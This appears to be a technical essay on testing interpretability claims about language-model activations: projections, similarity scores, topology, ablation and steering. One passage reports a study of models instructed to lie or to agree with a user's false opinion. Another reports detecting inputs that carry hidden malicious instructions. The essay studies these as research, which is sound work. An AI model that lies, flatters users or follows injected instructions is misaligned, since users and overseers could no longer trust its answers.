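Suppose a researcher asks 200 questions under the plain and jester prompts and records the activations at the same final token across 32 layers. In the plot, the two paths overlap until layer 12 and then separate. The claim to test is that the prompts begin to separate the activations around layer 12, in a direction shared across questions.

1. Split the questions into two halves of 100. Average the first half by condition and layer, which gives 66 rows including the initial embeddings, and fit one basis with one shared mean. Choose the layer of separation from this half only. Then project the other half and measure the final gap and the percentage of it already present at the chosen layer. If the gap nearly vanishes in the held-out questions, the claim fails.
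2. Swap the plain and jester labels in a random subset of the questions, moving each question's whole path at once. Refit the basis and repeat the held-out measurement 1,000 times. If 5% or more of the shuffles give a gap at least as large as the real one, there is no good evidence that the prompts differ on this plot.
3. Build random walks from the real updates in the way proposed for the 24 transformers, with one random rotation per layer for all the questions and both conditions. Then shuffle the order of the layers and add up the steps. With equal steps, such walks already show about 56% of the final gap at layer 12, because the gap grows as $\sin(\pi u/2)$. If the real percentage is within the range of the walks, layer 12 isn't special.
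4. Repeat the random rotations but keep the layers in order. These walks preserve when the conditions receive different updates, so they test only whether those differences build up in a consistent direction. If the real final gap is no larger than in the walks, the prompts may still act late, but the claim of a consistent pull across layers fails.
5. Resample the questions 1,000 times, refit the basis, and record the principal angles and the layer of separation. If that layer ranges from 5 to 20, the data don't support a claim about layer 12. If the largest angle is often close to 90 degrees, the plotted plane isn't a stable one to interpret.
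6. Repeat the analysis with all layers scaled to the same size, without the last layer, and without any coordinates that have massive values. Updates often get longer with depth, which can make a gradual separation look late and can also help the plot pass step 3. If scaling moves the separation to layer 3, the apparent split at layer 12 came mainly from the growth of the activations.

The researcher should choose the statistics and thresholds before running these tests, and report every version they tried. Passing steps 1, 2 and 5 would establish a repeatable difference between the prompts. The claim about layer 12 also needs steps 3 and 6, because a split caused only by growing activations would be just as repeatable.

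## Evidence from outside the projection

Most tests in that protocol still use scores on the fitted components. To avoid relying on the plotted plane, a researcher can measure activations in all their coordinates, or change the activations and check whether the model's output changes. But full-space measures have their own distortions, and an intervention can change the output for reasons unrelated to the shape on the plot.

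### Distances and angles in every coordinate

A distance in the full space uses every dimension, but long vectors can dominate it. Two activations that point the same way, with lengths 100 and 200, are 100 apart, while two perpendicular activations of length 10 are about 14 apart.

Cosine similarity is unaffected by vector length but depends on the origin. In *Context Is King*, David and Fomin (2026) told a Gemma model with 31 billion parameters to use a scrambled week, then compared its average activations for the seven weekdays. All seven averages shared a large common component, so the average cosine was high both for neighbours in the scrambled week (0.986) and for neighbours in the ordinary one (0.979). The difference became clear only after they subtracted the mean of the seven averages from each.

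Noise also inflates distances between averages. If the true means of two conditions differ by $\delta$, and each average is taken over $n$ activations with total noise variance $v_A$ or $v_B$ per activation, the expected squared distance between the averages is $\lVert\delta\rVert^2+(v_A+v_B)/n$. Splitting the questions into two halves lets us remove the extra term. If $a_1, b_1$ are the two conditions' averages from one half and $a_2, b_2$ those from the other, the dot product $(a_1-b_1)\cdot(a_2-b_2)$ has expected value $\lVert\delta\rVert^2$, as long as the noise in the two halves is independent.

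The angle between successive steps shows whether a path keeps its direction. Independent steps are about 90 degrees apart, but noisy points give a larger angle. Suppose the activations at successive tokens were independent random vectors $e_t$ around a fixed mean. The step into token $t$ is $e_t-e_{t-1}$ and the next step is $e_{t+1}-e_t$. Both contain $e_t$, with opposite signs, so their cosine is about

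$$\frac{-\lVert e\rVert^2}{2\lVert e\rVert^2} = -\frac12,$$

which is an angle of 120 degrees. A path that seems to double back at every token may therefore be nothing but noise.

### Rings that the prompt imposes

Similarity matrices compare whole arrangements of points. If $c_i$ is the average activation for day $i$ and $\bar c$ is the mean of these averages, David and Fomin compute

$$D_{ij} = 1-\cos(c_i-\bar c,\;c_j-\bar c)$$

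for every pair of days. They then take the rank correlation between these values and the number of steps between the days around the week. The score is the same however the activations are rotated, so researchers can compare it across models without aligning them. It also ignores any shift that moves all the points together, so it can't detect an offset between two prompt conditions.

David and Fomin used the score to test whether a prompt can rearrange the weekday circle. Their prompt redefined the calendar with the days in a scrambled order, then asked questions such as "What is 3 steps after Monday?" They recorded the activation at the prompt's final token, three quarters of the way through the layers, and averaged it over 36 questions for each day. Across ten scrambles, Gemma 31B scored 0.87 for the imposed order and −0.03 for the ordinary one. Qwen 9B scored higher for the ordinary order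 (0.44) than for the imposed one (0.10), and Llama 3.1 8B scored only 0.08 for the imposed order.

Part of the score could come from the answers the model was about to give. The models often got the longer questions wrong, and if their wrong answers fell near the starting day, neighbouring days would share answers and have similar activations. With only one-step questions, where no two days share a correct answer, the score in Gemma 31B was still 0.67. The imposed order also beat the ordinary one when the prompt only mentioned a day.

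The score does not distinguish well between a ring and an open arc. When the prompt listed the order without stating that the last day leads back to the first, Gemma 31B's scores for a circle and for a line differed by only 0.06. A more direct measure is the distance between the first and last days, divided by the typical distance between neighbouring days. This ratio was 2.09 when the prompt only listed the order and 1.09 when it also stated that the last day leads back to the first.

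Across eight models, the score for the imposed order had a rank correlation of 0.93 with the cleanness of the ring on a PCA plot (fewer self-crossings) and 0.83 with accuracy on one-step questions. The 0.93 is close to guaranteed, although David and Fomin present these as independent measures that converge. The inner products between the centred averages determine both the PCA plot and the similarity matrix, so the two can disagree much only if the plot leaves out a lot. The correlation is still a useful check on the projection, and it suggests that these plots were mostly faithful. In one scramble, Gemma 31B scored 0.81 in two dimensions and 0.82 in the full space. Qwen 27B scored 0.78 in two dimensions but 0.65 in the full space, so its plot made the ring look somewhat better than it was.

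Accuracy is measured separately, from the models' outputs. However, larger models tend to have both cleaner rings and better answers, and David and Fomin acknowledge that the correlations are "not independent of" this trend. With only eight models, a correlation of 0.83 would also be compatible with a true value anywhere from about 0.3 to nearly 1, even if the models were unrelated to each other. A better test would measure whether, within one model, scrambles that produce cleaner rings also produce more accurate answers.

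David and Fomin also replaced the activation at the token for the day in the question with the activation for another day. In all 84 trials, Gemma 31B's answer changed to the day that follows the replacement day, in the imposed order under the scrambled calendar and in the ordinary order without it. Random vectors of the same length produced that answer at the chance rate of 14%.

This shows that the model reads the day's identity from that token and applies whichever order the prompt set. But it doesn't test the ring, which David and Fomin measured at the end of the prompt. The activations at the day's own token still followed the ordinary week. A model that only looked up the next entry in the prompt's list would pass the same test. David and Fomin accept that the experiment doesn't identify which geometric direction carries the effect.

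### Detecting a loop with persistent homology

Persistent homology can detect loops without assuming an order or projecting the points onto a plane. *The Shape of Adversarial Influence* (Fay, García-Redondo and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual procedure, which draws an edge between any two points closer than a distance $\epsilon$ and fills in a triangle whenever three points are all connected. As $\epsilon$ grows, a loop appears when edges first enclose a hole and disappears when triangles cover it. A loop that lasts over a wide range of $\epsilon$ is more likely to be real than one that disappears almost immediately.

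For seven points evenly spaced on a circle of radius 1, neighbours are 0.87 apart, so the loop appears at $\epsilon=0.87$. It disappears at 1.95, when points three steps apart connect and the triangles cover the centre. Independent noise in many dimensions adds roughly the same amount to every squared distance, so if each point's noise has length 1, the loop lasts only from about 1.66 to 2.41. A misplaced point can hide the loop completely, because the loop can't appear until $\epsilon$ is large enough to bridge the largest gap.

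With so few points, even random data can produce a short-lived loop, so the loop's lifetime has to be compared with a baseline. When David and Fomin imposed a cycle on unrelated nouns, the longest-lived loop in Gemma 31B lasted 11.5 times as long as in random points. When they imposed a family tree instead, the ratio was 2.0 in Gemma 31B but 4.7 in Qwen 27B. They treat the method as confirmation rather than as a main test, which seems right for 7 to 12 points. The method also doesn't use the labels, so a circle of months in the wrong order would give the same result.

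Fay and colleagues had far more data. They compared ordinary inputs with inputs that contained hidden malicious instructions, using samples of 4,096 activations at each layer. Summaries of the loops and clusters separated the two kinds of sample perfectly. The ordinary classifiers they also tested had to classify one activation at a time, so the results aren't directly comparable. The most informative summary was the average distance at which separate clusters merged. This distance doesn't describe loops, and it would double if every activation became twice as long.

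### Directions that turn between layers

Yang and colleagues compared the true–false directions under honest and lying instructions by their cosine in the full residual stream, and used PCA only to display the result. The two directions were nearly parallel in early layers, perpendicular in the middle layers and almost opposite by the later ones. This pattern held across many of the 156 wordings of the instruction to lie. It also appeared when the model had to agree with a user's false opinion, and when it had to describe left and right from another person's viewpoint.

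No projection could have produced these cosines, but they don't establish that anything rotates. Suppose the model keeps a fixed direction $f$ for whether the statement is true, and gradually adds a perpendicular direction $a$, of the same length, for the answer it is about to give. Under the lying prompt, the answer has the opposite sign. If $g$ is the strength of the answer signal, the two measured directions are $f+ga$ and $f-ga$, and their cosine is

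$$\frac{1-g^2}{1+g^2}.$$

This falls from 1 to 0 as $g$ rises to 1, and reaches −0.8 at $g=3$, although neither $f$ nor $a$ changes direction. Yang and colleagues kept only the trials in which the model followed its instructions, so the answer was reversed in every lying trial they analysed. Having the model answer with letters, and varying which letter means "true", could separate the two explanations.

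Yang and colleagues also copied the average outputs of selected attention heads from lying runs into honest ones. Copying a handful of middle-layer heads recovered most of the effect on the answer and also produced the rotation, while copying the same number of random heads did almost nothing. They conclude that the behaviour and the rotation have a common cause, not that the rotation causes the lie. A growing answer signal would fit this result, because heads that reverse the answer would also reverse the answer's contribution to the measured direction.

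The analysis of single trials does use a projection. A classifier that followed each trial along three labelled directions distinguished honest answers, successful lies and failed lies with 90% accuracy, where guessing would give 33%. Its accuracy was 77% on lying instructions with unfamiliar wording.

### Removing a subspace

To test whether the model needs a set of directions, a researcher can remove them and let the model continue. If the columns of $U$ are the directions, the edited activation is

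$$h' = h-UU^\top(h-\mu),$$

which sets each score to its average. Leaving out $\mu$ sets the part of $h$ along those directions to zero instead.

*Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (Todd, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) tests principal components by removing them from a model's activations during a counting task. Llama 3.1 8B read text wrapped to a fixed width and had to predict where each line would end, which requires tracking the number of characters since the last line break. The researchers averaged the layer 5 activations for every count from 1 to 150. The averages formed a helix-like curve, and three principal components explained 96.8% of their variance. Removing these components raised the average error at a width of 150 from 7.6 to 22.5 characters, while removing a random three-dimensional subspace had no effect.

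The random control is necessary but easy to pass, because three random directions in 4,096 dimensions hold on average only 0.07% of an activation's squared length. Three other directions with as much variance as the components would be a fairer comparison. The components could also carry more than the character count, so it would help to test whether removing them damages ordinary word prediction.

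Todd and colleagues also removed a different three-dimensional subspace, spanned by probes they had trained to predict the count and its position on a helix. This had little effect at widths up to 150 but raised the error at larger widths. One explanation is that a direction from which a probe can predict the count may differ from the direction along which the activations change most as the count changes. The decoders and encoders in demixed PCA differ for the same reason. An ablation with no effect is therefore weak evidence that the model ignores the information.

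Removing a subspace can't show which shape inside it matters, because a helix, an arc and a straight line would all disappear. The helix's estimated period was 155 characters, so it makes about one turn over the 150 counts used to fit it. Smooth similarity between neighbouring counts would bend the first two components through most of a turn even without a helix. The third component rose almost steadily, which is harder to explain by smooth similarity. But when the researchers extended the range to 300, the curve did not make a second turn, and the share of variance that the ideal helix explained fell from 69% to 18%.

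Other experiments in the paper compare shapes more directly. The researchers trained a small set of added weights to bring the layer-5 activations closer to a target shape, without rewarding correct line breaks.

| Training target | Where the target lies | Average error in characters |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | – | 13.5 |
| Ideal helix | Probe directions | 7.3 |
| The count itself | One probe direction | 7.9 |
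| Evenly spaced line | One probe direction | 8.4 |
| Ideal helix | Random three-dimensional subspace | 10.6 |
| Ideal helix | Top three principal components | 13.2 |

The helix beats the plain count by only 0.6 characters, so most of the improvement seems to come from making the count clearer. The ideal helix was almost useless in the three principal components, even though removing those components had been very damaging.

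Copying only the improved helix coordinates into the original model lowered its error from 13.5 to 12.9, while copying the whole layer-5 activation lowered it to 7.3. Training towards the helix had therefore also improved something outside it.

### Moving along a curve or a straight line

Steering pushes an activation along a chosen direction instead of removing that direction. The basic control is an equally long push in a random direction. If only the chosen direction changes the model's behaviour as expected, then it can influence that behaviour. Steering along the Assistant Axis, for example, influenced persona adoption. This doesn't show whether the points on the plot form a meaningful curve. To test that, the researcher has to compare steering along the curve with steering along another path between the same endpoints.

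Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, did this in Llama 3.1 8B. They asked questions such as "What day is four days after Monday?", averaged the layer-28 activations for each correct answer, and fitted a smooth curve through the averages in a space of 64 principal components. They then replaced the model's activation with 50 successive points on one of two paths:

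$$\pi_{\text{line}}(t)=(1-t)h_0+th_1,\qquad \pi_{\text{curve}}(t)=s\big((1-t)u_0+tu_1\big).$$

Here $h_0$ and $h_1$ are the two endpoints, $u_0$ and $u_1$ are their positions along the curve, and $s$ converts a position into an activation. Between Monday and Friday, the curve made the model favour Tuesday, Wednesday and Thursday in turn. The straight line made the probability jump between days that are not neighbours. *Steering Along Manifolds to Control Neural Networks*, a summary by Goodfire, the interpretability company behind the work, includes a demonstration in which the straight line also made the model favour words that aren't days.

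To measure this, Wurgaft and colleagues fitted a second curve to the model's ordinary output probabilities and added up how far the outputs deviated from it along each path. They also ran the test in reverse, searching for activations that would make the outputs follow this second curve and measuring how well the resulting path matched the activation curve.

| Task | Output deviation, curve | Output deviation, line | Match to activation curve ($R^2$), reverse search | Match to activation curve ($R^2$), line |
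|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.34 | 0.93 | 0.77 | 0.42 |
| Months | 0.36 | 1.09 | 0.75 | 0.32 |
| Letters | 2.42 | 6.95 | 0.78 | 0.23 |
| Ages | 5.21 | 13.49 | 0.47 | 0.24 |

The curve kept the outputs about 2.8 times closer to normal, but it had a built-in advantage because it passes through or close to the averages for Tuesday, Wednesday and Thursday, where the model receives almost ordinary activations. A path of straight segments from each day's average to the next would have the same advantage without being curved. If that path did just as well, the result would support the order of the days but not the curve between them.

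The reverse search is better evidence, because the outputs guide the path. But it covered only the first 32 of the 64 components, and the $R^2$ ignores departures in directions that the activation curve doesn't use. Layer 28 is also close to the end of the model's 32 layers. Feucht and colleagues found that the model works out such answers by ordinary addition, which happens well before that layer. The steering could therefore work because the circle determines how the model reports its answer, even if the model doesn't use the circle to find it.

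The inside of the circle may be less unnatural than Wurgaft and colleagues suggest. They define natural outputs using questions with a single answer. In Gupta and colleagues' experiments, sentences that left it unclear which of two days was meant also moved activations towards the centre. An output split between two distant days would count as a large deviation in the steering study, although it could be the right response to a sentence that mentions both.

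Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, report that the output changes smoothly when they steer between averages for other concepts, including colours and temperatures. They say that calling these structures manifolds is partly convention and "partly hope", since nobody has established that real activations meet the strict definition.

### How a changed instruction moves activations

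Activations under two prompt conditions can differ in position, in the arrangement of their points, or both. In *Decomposing how prompting steers behavior*, Cheng and Kriegeskorte (2026) tested which of these differences affects the output. They gave three language models and three vision-language models the same texts or images under two instructions, such as "What topic is this text about?" and "What emotion does this text express?" At each layer, they fitted increasingly flexible maps from the activations under the first instruction to those under the second.

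| Map | Formula | What it can change |
|---|---|---|
| Translation | $x+b$ | The position of the whole set |
| Rotation with one scale | $b+c(x-a)Q$ | Also its orientation and size |
| Rotation with separate scales | $b+(x-a)QD$ | Also its stretch along each rotated axis |
| Affine | $b+(x-a)M$ | Any linear mixing of coordinates |
| Nonlinear | $b+g(x-a)$ | Also curved distortions |

Here $Q$ is a rotation or reflection, $D$ is a diagonal matrix, $M$ is any matrix, and $g$ is a small neural network. On held-out texts and images, translation explained the largest share of the change, and affine mixing added the next largest.

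The researchers then ran the model under the first instruction, replaced the final prompt token's activation at one layer with its mapped version, and scored the answer as if the model had received the second instruction. Translation alone moved the answers substantially towards the second instruction. Each more flexible map improved them further, with the clearest gap between translation and the rest. The affine map was the simplest one that nearly reproduced the arrangement of points under the second instruction, and the nonlinear map improved on it slightly.

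The translation is the difference between the two condition means, so the offset between two clusters on a shared plot can matter for behaviour, but it explains only part of the effect. Translation and rotation with uniform scaling both affected the output, even though neither changes the relative distances within a condition. Two conditions could therefore have identical similarity matrices and still produce different answers.

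It is less clear that the affine map works better because it restores the right arrangement. More flexible maps also reproduce the target activations more accurately in general, which alone could improve the answers. A useful control would add noise to the affine map's output until its total error matched the simpler map's. If the affine map still gave better answers, the arrangement would be a more convincing explanation.

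### Pathways the model does not normally use

An intervention can also change the output through a pathway the model does not normally use. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov et al., 2023) illustrates this with a network whose three hidden units have the values $(x, 0, x)$ for an input $x$, and whose output is $2h_2+h_3$. Normally, only the third unit affects the output. The first varies with $x$ but has no effect on the output, and the second would have an effect but is always zero.

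Suppose the input is 1, so the hidden state is (1, 0, 1) and the output is 1. A researcher takes a second run with input 5, whose hidden state is (5, 0, 5), and copies only its score along $(1,1,0)/\sqrt2$ into the first run. That score rises from $1/\sqrt2$ to $5/\sqrt2$, which adds 2 to each of the first two units. The state becomes (3, 2, 1) and the output becomes 5. The network therefore seems to store its input along this direction, although it never uses the direction to compute its output.

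Makelov and colleagues propose removing the part of the direction that has no effect on the output, then repeating the intervention. In the example, this leaves only the second unit, which is zero in both runs, so the intervention no longer has an effect. A genuine direction would keep most of its effect. They also recommend checking how much ordinary activations vary along each part.

*Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) reports a similar result in a real language model that had to choose which of two names correctly completed a sentence. Changing one learned direction in an MLP layer reduced the model's preference for the correct name by 46.7%, while replacing the layer's entire output had an effect of −8%. The paper adds that an edit along one direction is never longer than the full difference between the two states, so checking its size won't reveal the problem.

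Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object that the definition of an illusion is too broad. They show that it can include intuitive and desirable explanations, so the proposed test can reject explanations that Makelov and colleagues would accept. They attribute the illusions found in practice to how Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their directions. This is a good reason not to treat the test as final, but it doesn't explain why one direction has a much larger effect than the whole layer that contains it.

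Principal components are less exposed to this problem than directions trained to change the output. If the fitted activations never vary along a direction $z$, then $Sz=0$. For any component $u$ with variance $\lambda>0$,

$$z\cdot u = \frac{z\cdot Su}{\lambda} = 0,$$

so the component contains none of $z$. In the tiny network, PC1 is $(1,0,1)/\sqrt2$ and leaves the second unit alone. The protection isn't complete, because a large enough push along a component can still activate later parts of the model that ordinary inputs leave idle.

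A shared basis weakens this protection further. A direction that never varies under the plain system prompt may vary a lot under the jester prompt, and so appear in the pooled PC1. Pushing plain activations along PC1 could activate a pathway that plain prompts never use. The resulting change would be good evidence that the direction can make a response more jester-like, but not that it explains why ordinary plain responses differ from each other.
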